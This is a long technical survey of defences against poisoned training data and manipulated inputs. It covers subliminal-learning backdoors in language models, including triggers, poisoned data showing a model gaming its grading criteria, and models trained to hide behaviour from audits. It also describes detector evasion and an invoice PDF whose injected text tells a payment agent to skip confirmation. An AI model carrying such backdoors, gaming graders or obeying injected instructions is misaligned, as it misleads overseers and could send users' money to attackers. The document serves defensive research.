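The data also differed. A list of numbers carries little meaning, so its signal probably lies in token choices peculiar to one model, and changing the prompt or teacher can disrupt it. Draganov and colleagues suggest that the answers in their dataset instead carry associations between wording and subject that many models learn from ordinary text. Such associations could survive rewriting and affect unrelated models. In support of this, Gemma 3 named Catholicism more than 50% of the time after training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended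 requests, compared with less than 20% for answers to moderately open-ended ones. But nobody has identified the features responsible.

Draganov and colleagues also took half the answers from one teacher, Gemma, and half from another, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 Mini then named the United Kingdom and Catholicism 44% of the time each, and Reagan 22%. Reagan's rate had been 76% with Gemma's data alone and 42% with GPT-4.1's, so mixing may have weakened that attack. Both teachers had the same bias, however, so the test doesn't show what would happen if only one did.

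Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that it is typically absent when training adjusts all of a model's parameters but can be strong with low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added parameters. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models.

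A model's failure to change after training on a dataset is poor evidence that the data was clean. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) saw almost no transfer of a preference to two Llama models under the usual training method. The preference appeared when they added a few meaningless tokens to the models' instructions, or trained only the part of the model that represents input tokens. An operator could therefore test a dataset, find no effect and pass it to someone whose training method produces the effect.

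### When clean data helps the attacker

Adding clean data can help against corruption that instils a general preference. According to *Homeopathic Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues nearly eliminated subliminal transfer by taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher. In Phantom Transfer, an attack using 2,000 poisoned examples and 3,000 clean ones worked as well as one using 4,000 and 6,000. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so enough clean data would weaken it.

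Clean data can have the opposite effect on a backdoor, as the earlier experiment with the name Michael showed. Another experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* combined this with subliminal learning. A teacher instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and with twenty times as many poisoned lists, the student answered in German at most 4% of the time.

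In the poisoned data, the name always appears together with the number task, so training cannot separate their effects. The clean lists show that the task alone does not go with the trait, which leaves the name. The paper describes this with a simple regression model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here L is the strength of the trait when the trigger is present, as a fraction of its strength in the teacher. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, in training. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves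 it at 3%. The model does not explain why a large enough amount of poison can sometimes work without clean data.

The increase was smaller for a more worrying behaviour, giving misaligned answers to general questions. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for its tasks, under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the student gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. It stayed at about 4% to 5% under an ordinary instruction, so a test without the special instruction would have missed the change. Replacing the clean answers with general instruction data gave 9.7%, and replacing them with mathematics problems gave 6.0%.

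These experiments used two small language models and a handwritten-digit classifier, so the effect may differ in larger models. Still, they show that testing a suspect batch by training a model on it alone could miss a backdoor that appears only in the final mixture. Removing the distinguishing feature may be a better remedy than dilution. When the researchers deleted the names from all the number prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings tested. They suggest that, before mixing sources, operators standardise templates and tags that reveal where data came from, but they have not tested this. An attacker could also choose a trigger that the operator has no reason to remove.

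### Testing the dataset as a whole

Evidence too weak to show that one example is corrupted can be strong across a dataset. Suppose a classifier flags 55% of examples from a biased teacher and 50% from an unbiased one. A flag on a single example is almost no evidence of bias. But given 10,000 independent examples from each teacher, the classifier would flag about 5,500 from the biased one and 5,000 from the unbiased one, and chance would typically shift either count by only about 50. The operator still couldn't tell which examples to delete, but would have good reason to reject the source. Draganov and colleagues' classifier had a weak signal like this, but they used it only to filter individual examples. Training such a classifier also requires known examples of the same type of poison.

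Hu, Koyejo and Potts developed a method called SALVE that does not need known poison. It searches for the instruction that best explains the whole dataset. They prove that, given enough unfiltered data, no instruction predicts the teacher's answers better than the one the teacher received. SALVE approximates that instruction in three steps:

1. Keep the model's parameters fixed and put a list of adjustable numbers where its instructions would normally go. Adjust the numbers until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
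2. Ask the model to put those numbers into words, one sentence at a time.
3. Use each candidate text as the instruction, measure how well the model then predicts the data, and keep the best candidates.

On number lists from teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other methods of searching for the text never did. SALVE also worked on data that had failed to change the student model.

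They then tested SALVE on preference data, in which each example pairs a better answer with a worse one, using examples they had selected to make models flattering or malicious. For almost every student model, at least one of three runs produced an instruction that described the trait well. On randomly chosen preference data, the results almost never matched the trait. But this control counted only matches with the expected trait, so it doesn't show how often SALVE would attribute some other trait to clean data. The recovered instructions can contain invented details, and one included an unrelated dislike of carbohydrates. A single instruction may also capture only the strongest pattern in a dataset.

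### Auditing the model's behaviour

An operator can also examine the trained model instead of its data. Draganov and colleagues used three methods to audit models trained to favour Reagan, and others with a backdoor that made them favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan. The first, Petri, is an automated auditor in which one language model questions the audited model at length and another scores the conversation. The second has the audited model complete a phrase such as "My loyalty is to". The third asks it directly about its favourite things, its loyalties and what it should avoid mentioning. For the last two, GPT-5 judged whether something was wrong.

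| Audit | Reagan preference | Clean model | Backdoor | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, need for attention out of 10 | 6.2–7.8 | 6.4 | 6.2–7.8 | 6.4 |
| Completing a phrase, share flagged | 60–100% | 40% | 10–50% | 40% |
| Direct questions, share flagged | 100% | 30% | 0–80% | 10% |

Petri hardly distinguished poisoned models from the clean one. Direct questions always flagged the simple preference, but the false-positive rate was high. If 5% of models were poisoned, only about one flag in seven would be correct. The false-positive rate could be quite different for other models, since one clean Gemma model served as the control for all four students.

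None of these audits requires the operator to know the target, but that knowledge would help a great deal. Asking a poisoned model for its favourite president would often reveal the preference at once. The direct questions, which did not include the backdoor's trigger, flagged the backdoored Gemma model 80% of the time but the other three models at most 20% of the time.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test built from 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties. An auditing agent did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had implanted the behaviour. Models trained on documents about the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it.

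### Looking inside the model

Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, looks for an unknown trait in the changes that training makes to a model's parameters. The operator needs several datasets from the same teacher and trains a separate copy of the same original model on each. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should change each copy in much the same way, while the skills that the copies learn should vary from dataset to dataset. STIFLE therefore takes the average change Δ̄ and gives less weight to directions in which the copies differ:

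û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where S is the matrix of variances and covariances across the copies.

Suppose three datasets change a model by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of a hidden trait, and by 2, 5 and 8 in the direction of a useful skill. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 6, and the two sets of changes are uncorrelated. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.83 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait.

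The operator then exaggerates the change in that direction and reads what the model writes. In tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the model's performance. But STIFLE always returns a direction, even for clean data, so someone has to judge whether it represents a trait or only a skill. The method also assumes that the tasks don't require the trait and that the teacher passes it on consistently.

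Auditors can also compare a model's internal activations before and after training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that students imitate their teachers in individual activations rather than in broader meaning, so an auditor looking for a recognisable concept might miss the change. *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) similarly found that the internal changes in GPT-2, a small, old model, resembled those of ordinary fine-tuning.

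### Asking the model what it has learned

A model may be able to describe its own training better than an auditor can infer it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported that language models are aware of behaviours they have learned. Hu, Koyejo and Potts cite this as evidence that a model can sometimes describe a behaviour it has learned. An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), found that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too.

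Self-report works without a list of suspected traits, but the model's answers may be vague. When direct questions exposed the Reagan preference in the Phantom Transfer audits, GPT-5's explanations mentioned Reagan in only 40% of audits of GPT-4.1 and 30% of audits of Gemma 3, and never for the other two models. The explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism for the backdoored models. An attacker can also train a model to hide what it has learned. The AuditBench models do not disclose their behaviour when asked directly.

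*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tries to make self-reports more reliable. The researchers train many copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour. They then train one small add-on that makes each copy describe its own behaviour, and apply it to models whose behaviour they want to discover. One group of training models answers mathematics questions correctly only when given a password, so the training also covers behaviour that depends on a trigger. The operator needs access to the model's parameters and a varied collection of altered models, but doesn't need to know how the suspect model behaves. The add-on can report behaviours that a model does not have, so the researchers added a second training stage to reduce these false reports.

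## Abstaining on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs

A model with clean training data and no hidden behaviour can still make mistakes on the inputs it receives after release. The main defence at that stage is to abstain on some inputs. One common rule is to abstain on outliers, which lie far from the training data. Another is to abstain on ambiguous inputs, on which models that fit the training data equally well disagree.

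Suppose the good mail in a spam filter's training set has at most three sales words and three links per message, and the spam has at least ten of each. A filter that counts only sales words and another that counts only links, each with a cutoff of seven, both fit this data perfectly. They may then receive these messages:

| Message | Sales words | Links | Word filter | Link filter | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
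| Sale notice with one link | 12 | 1 | Spam | Good | Ambiguous |
| Very long catalogue | 60 | 60 | Spam | Spam | Outlier |
| Spam with its sales pitch in a picture | 2 | 1 | Good | Good | Neither |

The picture spam looks like ordinary good mail to both filters. Neither rule would make the system abstain, although both filters are wrong.

Image classifiers can be confidently wrong about manipulated images. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a classifier that correctly labelled a photograph as a panda with 57% confidence. After researchers made a tiny change to the image, the classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. A rule that sends low-confidence images to a person would have flagged the original photograph and accepted the altered one.

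### Answering correctly or not at all

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, asked when a learner can avoid wrong answers altogether. In their KWIK framework, an adversary picks the true rule from a known set of hypotheses and then picks every input. The learner must either predict the answer to within ε or reply "don't know". A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the chance of failure must be at most δ. After each "don't know", the learner sees the answer, so it has in effect queried an oracle. The number of "don't knows" must also stay within a fixed limit, whatever inputs the adversary picks, to rule out a learner that never makes a prediction.

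The earlier algorithm that keeps every plausible hypothesis, run with no allowance for false labels, meets these requirements when the set of hypotheses H is finite and the answers are truthful. It replies "don't know" whenever the remaining hypotheses disagree, and the answer it then receives eliminates at least one of them. Disagreement requires at least two hypotheses, so the learner replies "don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

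An adversary who picks the inputs can make the learner say "don't know" as many times as its limit allows. For example, if there are 1,001 possible spam thresholds from 0.000 to 1.000 and the true one is 1.000, the attacker can send messages that score 0.0005, 0.0015 and so on up to 0.9995. Each label rules out only one threshold, so the learner says "don't know" 1,000 times. A learner that could choose its own queries would need only ten to find the threshold.

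The algorithm can still abstain far less often than one that memorises answers. Li, Littman and Walsh imagine a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons, a learner that memorised the outcome for each possible group might abstain 1,024 times. The algorithm would abstain at most 89 times, because there are only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker.

A KWIK learner can also deduce the answer for an input unlike any it has seen. Suppose the cost of a road is an unknown weighted sum of three features. If a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1, a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, but the cost of one with features (0, 0, 1) is still unknown. With d features, the learner needs to say "don't know" at most d times if the answers it is given are exact.

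The learner needs more answers when the answers are noisy. If users disagree about whether a newsletter is spam, estimating the share who would call it spam to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, takes about ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) answers. An estimate within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 184.

A learner that must avoid every mistake can be forced to abstain very often. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give an example that amounts to a filter that must block exactly one of all the possible 20-bit messages. Until that message appears, any new one might be it, so the filter may reply "don't know" 1,048,575 times. If the filter may make one mistake, it can accept every message until it wrongly accepts the one it should block, and that mistake reveals the rule.

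More generally, they show that allowing one mistake cuts the limit from |H| − 1 to about √(2|H|), or from 1,000 to about 45 for the thresholds. A simpler version of their method follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses if fewer than √|H| disagree with it, and otherwise replies "don't know". With 1,001 thresholds, each "don't know" before the mistake removes at least 32 thresholds, and the mistake leaves fewer than 32. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful the worst single mistake could be, because the adversary chooses the input on which it happens.

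### Ambiguity as an alignment problem

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed eight research problems in making advanced AI systems act as their operators intend. One was inductive ambiguity identification, which means recognising when the training data does not settle the right answer, and asking a person only then. They argue that human values are too complex to write down, so a system will have to learn them from examples, and the examples won't cover every situation.

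An old parable illustrates the problem. An army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but every Soviet tank in the training photographs stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, so the network learned to judge brightness. A KWIK learner that considered both tank type and brightness would reply "don't know" to an American tank in sunshine, and the correct label would then eliminate the brightness hypothesis.

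Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted guarantees that a system would eventually make no significant mistakes, since a single one could be catastrophic. They judged the assumptions behind existing methods too strong for such guarantees. Active learning usually assumes either very simple hypotheses or test inputs drawn independently from a distribution that the learner can sample during training. Spammers break the second assumption when they rewrite messages to get past a filter. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that includes the right one at a rate such as about 95%, needs an assumption almost as strong, and its error rate is too high if one error could be a disaster.

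KWIK learning requires no assumption about where the inputs come from, but efficient algorithms exist only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite classes and linear rules with few features. The true rule must also belong to the class. An extension that relaxes this requirement may need a number of labels that grows exponentially with the number of features, even for linear rules.

The picture spam shows why a KWIK learner's hypothesis set must include the true rule. The two filters agree on the wrong label because neither examines pictures. If the set also contained a filter that read text in pictures, the filters would disagree and the learner would ask for the label. An attacker can therefore make a KWIK learner confidently wrong by exploiting a feature that none of its hypotheses uses.

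The MIRI talk proposes a weaker assumption. The system starts with a probability distribution Q over possible rules, which may differ from the true distribution P as long as

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f

If Q gives an event probability q, the event's true probability is then at most kq. If k is 100 and the operator will accept a 1% risk of a serious error, the system should ask unless it estimates the risk at 0.01% or less. The talk reports promising but incomplete results, and an operator would still have to guess k.

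Pretraining may help by giving a model more of the relevant features. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained image models to tell land birds from water birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the birds appeared against a matching background, a correlation like the one in the tank parable. The models then used uncertainty sampling to select more photographs for labelling.

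With uncertainty sampling, pretrained models chose far more images of birds on mismatched backgrounds than random selection did. They needed a fifth as many labels to match random selection's final accuracy, and were 11 percentage points more accurate with the same number of labels. On three other datasets, random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels. Uncertainty sampling did not help models without pretraining, and sometimes made them worse. This may be because bird type and background were much easier to separate in the pretrained models' internal representations, and a model that cannot distinguish the bird from its background cannot be uncertain about which one matters. These experiments tested natural ambiguity, not deliberate manipulation.

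### Checking a batch of inputs together

An attacker who finds one input that a classifier gets wrong can send it thousands of times. If a rule judges each input separately and does not abstain on the first copy, it will not abstain on the others. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the learner examine a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before deciding where to abstain. The attacker knows the classifier and the algorithm and can replace any number of inputs with anything, but the true labelling rule must stay the same and belong to a known class.

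Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for a rival classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only inputs that the system has not yet rejected.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and repeat until no such rival exists.

Suppose the labelled mail shows only that the spam threshold lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and the classifier h uses 0.51. A KWIK learner would abstain on every message between those scores. Rejectron would classify such messages as good if the batch contained only a few. But if they made up 30% of the batch and ε was 5%, it would find that a threshold of 0.49 disagreed with h on all of them, and it would abstain.

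The true rule agrees with h on all the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted inputs, the true rule would itself qualify as a rival, and the algorithm would not have stopped. So at most a share ε of the batch can be errors. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, and unmodified inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, so it should reject few of them. With probability 1 − δ, the share of unmodified inputs on which it abstains is at most

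((2d/ε) · log₂ 2n + log₂ 1/δ) / n

where d is the complexity of the class, as before, and n is the number of labelled examples and of inputs in the batch.

For thresholds, 10,000 labelled messages are enough to limit both errors and false abstentions to about 5.4%, with 99% confidence. Lowering the limit on errors to 1% raises the limit on false abstentions to 29%. Limiting both to 1% would take roughly 400,000 labelled messages.

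Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, the combined rate of errors and false abstentions cannot fall faster than √(d/n), whereas the error without an attacker falls roughly as d/n. More data may not help enough if even the best rule in the class makes some errors. If that rule errs 2% of the time, for example, no method can guarantee that errors and false abstentions will both be below 5%.

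The total number of abstentions can be as high as the number of false abstentions plus the number of inputs the attacker changed, so an attacker who controls most of the batch can make the system abstain on most of it. The system may also abstain more often for some users than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where the training data underrepresents some groups of people, as in classifying gender from photographs.

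One experiment tested a simplified version of the batch method on handwritten letters. Half of the 48,000 test images were genuine. The other half consisted of 3,000 copies each of eight misclassified images, one per letter, with a single pixel changed slightly in each copy. SelectiveNet, a neural network that decides separately for each image whether to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% in this attack. Since half the test images were genuine, the 77% must refer mainly to the copies. The simplified batch method trained a second classifier to tell test images from training images, and abstained on those the classifier most clearly recognised as test images. With a suitable cutoff, it kept both errors and false abstentions low.

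### Gradual shifts

The simplified method is close to a shift test, which compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference sample to see whether the data has changed. A shift test can reveal changes too small to see in any single input.

Suppose the anomaly scores of ordinary mail have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system abstains on messages that score above 2.33, which make up 1% of the mail. An attacker then raises the average to 0.05. In a week with 10,000 messages, the system abstains on about 113 instead of 100, and this increase is little more than the usual variation of about 10. But the average of 10,000 scores usually varies by about 0.01, so a shift test on the average would easily detect the change.

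An attacker can also change the mail slowly enough to escape some shift tests. If the average rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week and the operator compares each week's mail with the previous week's, the change is hard to distinguish from chance, because the difference between two weekly averages normally varies by about 0.014 standard deviations. After 50 weeks, the average has risen by one standard deviation. If the operator also resets the cutoff each week so that the system abstains on 1% of the mail, the number of abstentions does not rise as the mail changes.

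Comparing each week's mail with a fixed sample from before the attack would reveal the shift within about five weeks, when it reaches 0.10. But honest mail changes too, so a fixed reference will eventually raise a false alarm. A shift in the average does not show which messages caused it or whether it was deliberate. After an alarm, the operator can have an analyst check a random sample of recent mail.

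### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A spam filter often has to classify messages before it has a full batch. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream in which most inputs may come from an attacker. The other inputs are clean and drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The learner never finds out which inputs are clean, but it sees the correct label after every input. Every mistake counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

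This way of counting makes a large difference for thresholds. A learner that abstains whenever the remaining thresholds disagree makes no mistakes, and over T messages it abstains on at most about 2 ln T clean ones, or about 28 for a million messages. After n clean messages, the next clean one can fall in the region of disagreement only if it is closer to the true threshold than every earlier clean message on its side. At most two of the n + 1 messages are the closest on their side, so the chance is at most 2/(n + 1). Adding these chances over T messages gives the bound of about 2 ln T. The attacker's messages can only shrink the region of disagreement, because their labels are correct.

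The KWIK limit for the same problem was 1,000 because it also counts abstentions on the attacker's inputs. Ignoring those abstentions is reasonable if abstaining only delays a message, but if an analyst reads every message on which the filter abstains, the attacker can still take up all of the analyst's time.

With more complicated rules, a learner that abstains at every disagreement may abstain on almost everything. Goel and colleagues instead let the learner make a few informative mistakes. They measure the remaining uncertainty by ρ_k, the probability that the remaining rules can label k random clean inputs in every possible way. For each new input, the learner calculates what ρ_k would become if the label were spam and if it were good. If both values would be at least 60% of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake cuts ρ_k to less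 than 60% of its current value. Once ρ_k is very small, the learner moves to k − 1.

Over T inputs, the method makes at most d² ln T mistakes and abstains on an average of 6d clean inputs. If d is 10 and T is one million, that means at most about 1,400 mistakes and an average of 60 abstentions on clean inputs. The method works equally well if the learner never sees the labels of inputs on which it abstains, so nobody has to label those inputs.

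Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduce these numbers to about 480 mistakes and two abstentions. They combine all the levels of k in one measure:

Θ = Σ β^k ρ_k, for k from 0 to d

Each mistake cuts Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3). The expected number of clean abstentions is at most 2T/β. Setting β = T gives the figures above.

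Both methods require the learner to know the distribution of clean inputs. Without this knowledge, the learner makes mistakes or abstains on clean inputs far more often. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the best possible trade-off is about T^α mistakes and dT^(1−α) clean abstentions, where the operator can choose any α from 0 up to 1. Balancing the two gives about √(dT) of each, or roughly 3,200 in the same example, ignoring constants. This result assumes that the attacker fixes all the injected inputs in advance.

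If the attacker adapts to the learner's decisions, the limits for linear classifiers include a term of p⁵ (ln T)⁵, where p is the number of features and T is the number of inputs. With a million inputs, this term is about 500,000 for one feature and exceeds the number of inputs for two. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) extends the approach to labels with random errors, but only for thresholds and a known distribution.

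### Detecting altered images

Attackers can make a neural network misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Classifying such images correctly proved difficult, so many researchers tried to detect and reject them instead.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against a strong attack that took no account of the detector. Attackers with knowledge of the detector could evade all ten. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

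One of the ten detectors was a second neural network trained to recognise altered images. It caught 98% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. On CIFAR-10 photographs, catching 70% meant wrongly flagging 40% of normal images, so a flagged image was less than twice as likely as an average one to be altered. When the attack took the detector into account, it succeeded on every digit tested with only about 10% more alteration. The detector had learned to recognise one kind of attack, and Carlini and Wagner conclude that the supposed differences between altered and natural images were not inherent.

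Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a mathematical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Suppose a detector classifies an image correctly and, for any alteration of it up to size ε, either still gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that gives the right label for alterations up to ε/2, without ever rejecting anything:

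1. Run the detector, and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose the attacker has moved an image by ε/2. The detector accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered image, so the search will find at least one accepted image. Every image in the search is at most ε from the original, so any label the detector gives one of them is correct. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

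The search is far too slow to use on real images, but researchers can use the result to compare claims about detectors with what is known about classifiers. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector was claimed to be 75% accurate on CIFAR-10 for alterations up to 2.9, which implies a classifier that is 75% accurate for alterations up to 1.45. The best known classifier was 30% accurate. Most of the 14 papers had not tested their detector against an attacker who targeted it.

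A very slow classifier might be this robust, in which case the claims might be true. Tramèr thinks this unlikely because data, rather than computing power, seems to limit the robustness of existing classifiers. Detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees also fit the theory. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed accuracy was 37% with rejection, and 39% without rejection against alterations half as large.

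Tramèr's result suggests that letting a system abstain at most doubles the size of alteration it can withstand. The proof requires a measure of distance between images, so it does not cover attacks such as sticking a patch on an object. The result is also consistent with the guarantees for arbitrary inputs, which assume that the true rule belongs to a known class and, in the case of Goldwasser and colleagues, that the system sees a whole batch of inputs.

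Recent detectors perform very well against standard attacks. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The detector averages scores from several of CLIP's layers, and a second classifier checks each alarm before the system rejects the image. It caught 99.97% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 27 of 100,000 normal images, while the best competing detector caught 95.56% and wrongly flagged 89. If one image in 10,000 were altered, about 27% of VoteAlign's flags would be correct, which would be a manageable rate for a human reviewer. However, these figures are for one standard attack, PGD, so they do not show how well the detector would withstand an attacker who targeted it.

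A detector may also recognise attacks that were not in its training data. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a detector only on PGD images and found that it still performed well on four other standard attacks. This is useful against attackers who rely on published methods, but Carlini and Wagner's second network also recognised kinds of attack it had not trained on, and it failed once the attacker took the network into account.

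## How an agent flags suspicious data for review

A detector can only flag suspicious data, so the system also needs a rule for what to do next. This rule matters most for agents that can make payments, because a manipulated input can lead them to send money that nobody can recover.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. It opens a PDF that appears to come from a regular supplier. The PDF contains new bank details, a claim that the finance department has already approved the change, and an instruction to pay without asking for confirmation.

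### From the first warning to the next payment

Two things in the document are suspicious. A prompt-injection detector might recognise the sentence about skipping confirmation as a command, and ordinary software can find the new account number by comparing the invoice with the company's records.

Checking the account number against the one on file is more dependable than using the injection detector. Suppose 2% of the notices of new bank details a company receives are fraudulent, and half of the fraudulent notices tell the reader to skip confirmation, while only one honest notice in 1,000 does. A notice with that instruction is then about 91% likely to be fraudulent. A notice without it still has about a 1% chance of being fraudulent, which is high for a payment of several thousand dollars. An attacker who leaves the instruction out may get past the injection detector, but the account number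 will still differ from the one on file.

Comparing data with records would also catch many tricks that involve no hidden instructions. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine fell for a seller's trap at least once. Repeat charges and quotes above the list price made up 79% of these incidents, and a program with access to past payments and a price list could check for both.

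Once the agent has reason to suspect the new details, it should withhold the payment and carry on with work that they cannot affect. It can still pay other suppliers and match the invoice to a purchase order, since a person can easily undo the match. It should not reply to the email to ask whether the change is real, because an attacker would confirm it.

The agent's software should then save the original file, the full email and the time of arrival. A summary by the agent is not enough because it may omit the text that caused the problem, such as a line in white type. The software should also mark the new account number as unverified. Otherwise the number could end up in the supplier database or the agent's notes, where a later task could use it without opening the PDF.

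The agent next reports the document to a reviewer, who acts as the oracle. The reviewer should call the supplier on a phone number the company already had, because the number in the PDF may be the attacker's.

If the supplier confirms the change, the reviewer updates the record and the agent pays. The agent should restart from a point before it read the document, because otherwise the instruction to skip confirmation stays in the text it is working from and could affect the next payment. The approval should cover only this supplier and this account.

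If the supplier knows nothing about the change, the company should cancel any payment that used the new details and look for other documents from the same sender. If nobody can reach the supplier, the payment stays on hold.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A useful flag has five parts:

| Part | In the invoice case |
|---|---|
| The item | The original PDF, with the new account number and the sentence about confirmation highlighted |
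| Its origin | An email from an address the supplier has never used before, under the supplier's letterhead |
| The reason | The account differs from the one in the last 26 payments, and the text tells the agent to skip a check |
| What it would have changed | The destination of this $5,000 invoice and of every later payment to the supplier |
| What has already relied on it | One draft payment, now on hold, and a supplier list that another agent copied six minutes later |

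The entry for origin should separate what the company's systems recorded from what is written in the document. Anyone can copy a letterhead, but the sender's address and the email's route are harder to fake. The reason for the flag should be something the reviewer can check, not just a score such as "87% suspicious".

The last part is easy to leave out, and it matters most when the warning comes late. If the agent paid three invoices to the new account before the fourth raised an alarm, rejecting the fourth would still leave the company with three stolen payments and a false supplier record. To trace this damage, the system has to log which documents each action used. Without that log, someone would have to examine every payment since the PDF arrived.

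The agent should write only part of the flag, because it has read the attacker's text, which may have persuaded it that the change is routine. Ordinary software can fill in the origin, the two account numbers and the list of affected actions from its logs, and the agent can add its reason. If another language model reads the flags first, it is exposed to the same hidden instructions and needs the same protection.

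### When a flag is worth its cost

Whether to flag a document depends on the probability p that it is corrupt, the cost c of a review, and the loss L from acting on corrupt data. Acting without a review costs pL on average. A review costs c, if the reviewer always reaches the right answer. The agent should therefore flag the document when pL is greater than c, or

p > c/L

If the supplier receives $5,000 a month and would probably complain after two missed payments, L is $10,000. With a review cost of $5, the threshold is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, so the agent should flag any document with at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of being corrupt. The notice without the suspicious sentence has about a 1% chance, which is 20 times the threshold.

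At such a low threshold, most flags may be false alarms, and the probability of corruption is hard to estimate. A company would have to check about 20,000 documents with a 0.05% chance of corruption to find ten corrupt ones. A fixed rule, such as flagging every change of bank details, is easier to get right than a detector that must distinguish a 0.04% chance of corruption from a 0.06% chance.

The threshold depends on the action, and for a single $100 purchase it is 5%. Delays add to the cost of review, so if each flag also led to a $20 late fee, c would be $25 and the threshold for the invoice would rise to 0.25%. If reviewers catch only a share r of the corrupt documents they review, each review prevents less damage and the threshold becomes c/(rL). For the invoice without the late fee, missing half of the corrupt documents raises the threshold from 0.05% to 0.1%.

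### Too many flags for the reviewer

The formula assumes that a reviewer is always available. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 documents a month, each with a possible loss of $10,000:

| Document | Number a month | Chance of corruption | Expected loss per document without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bank details, unfamiliar sender | 20 | 5% | $500 |
| New bank details, usual sender | 80 | 0.5% | $50 |
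| Unusual amount or wording | 400 | 0.1% | $10 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 0.001% | $0.10 |

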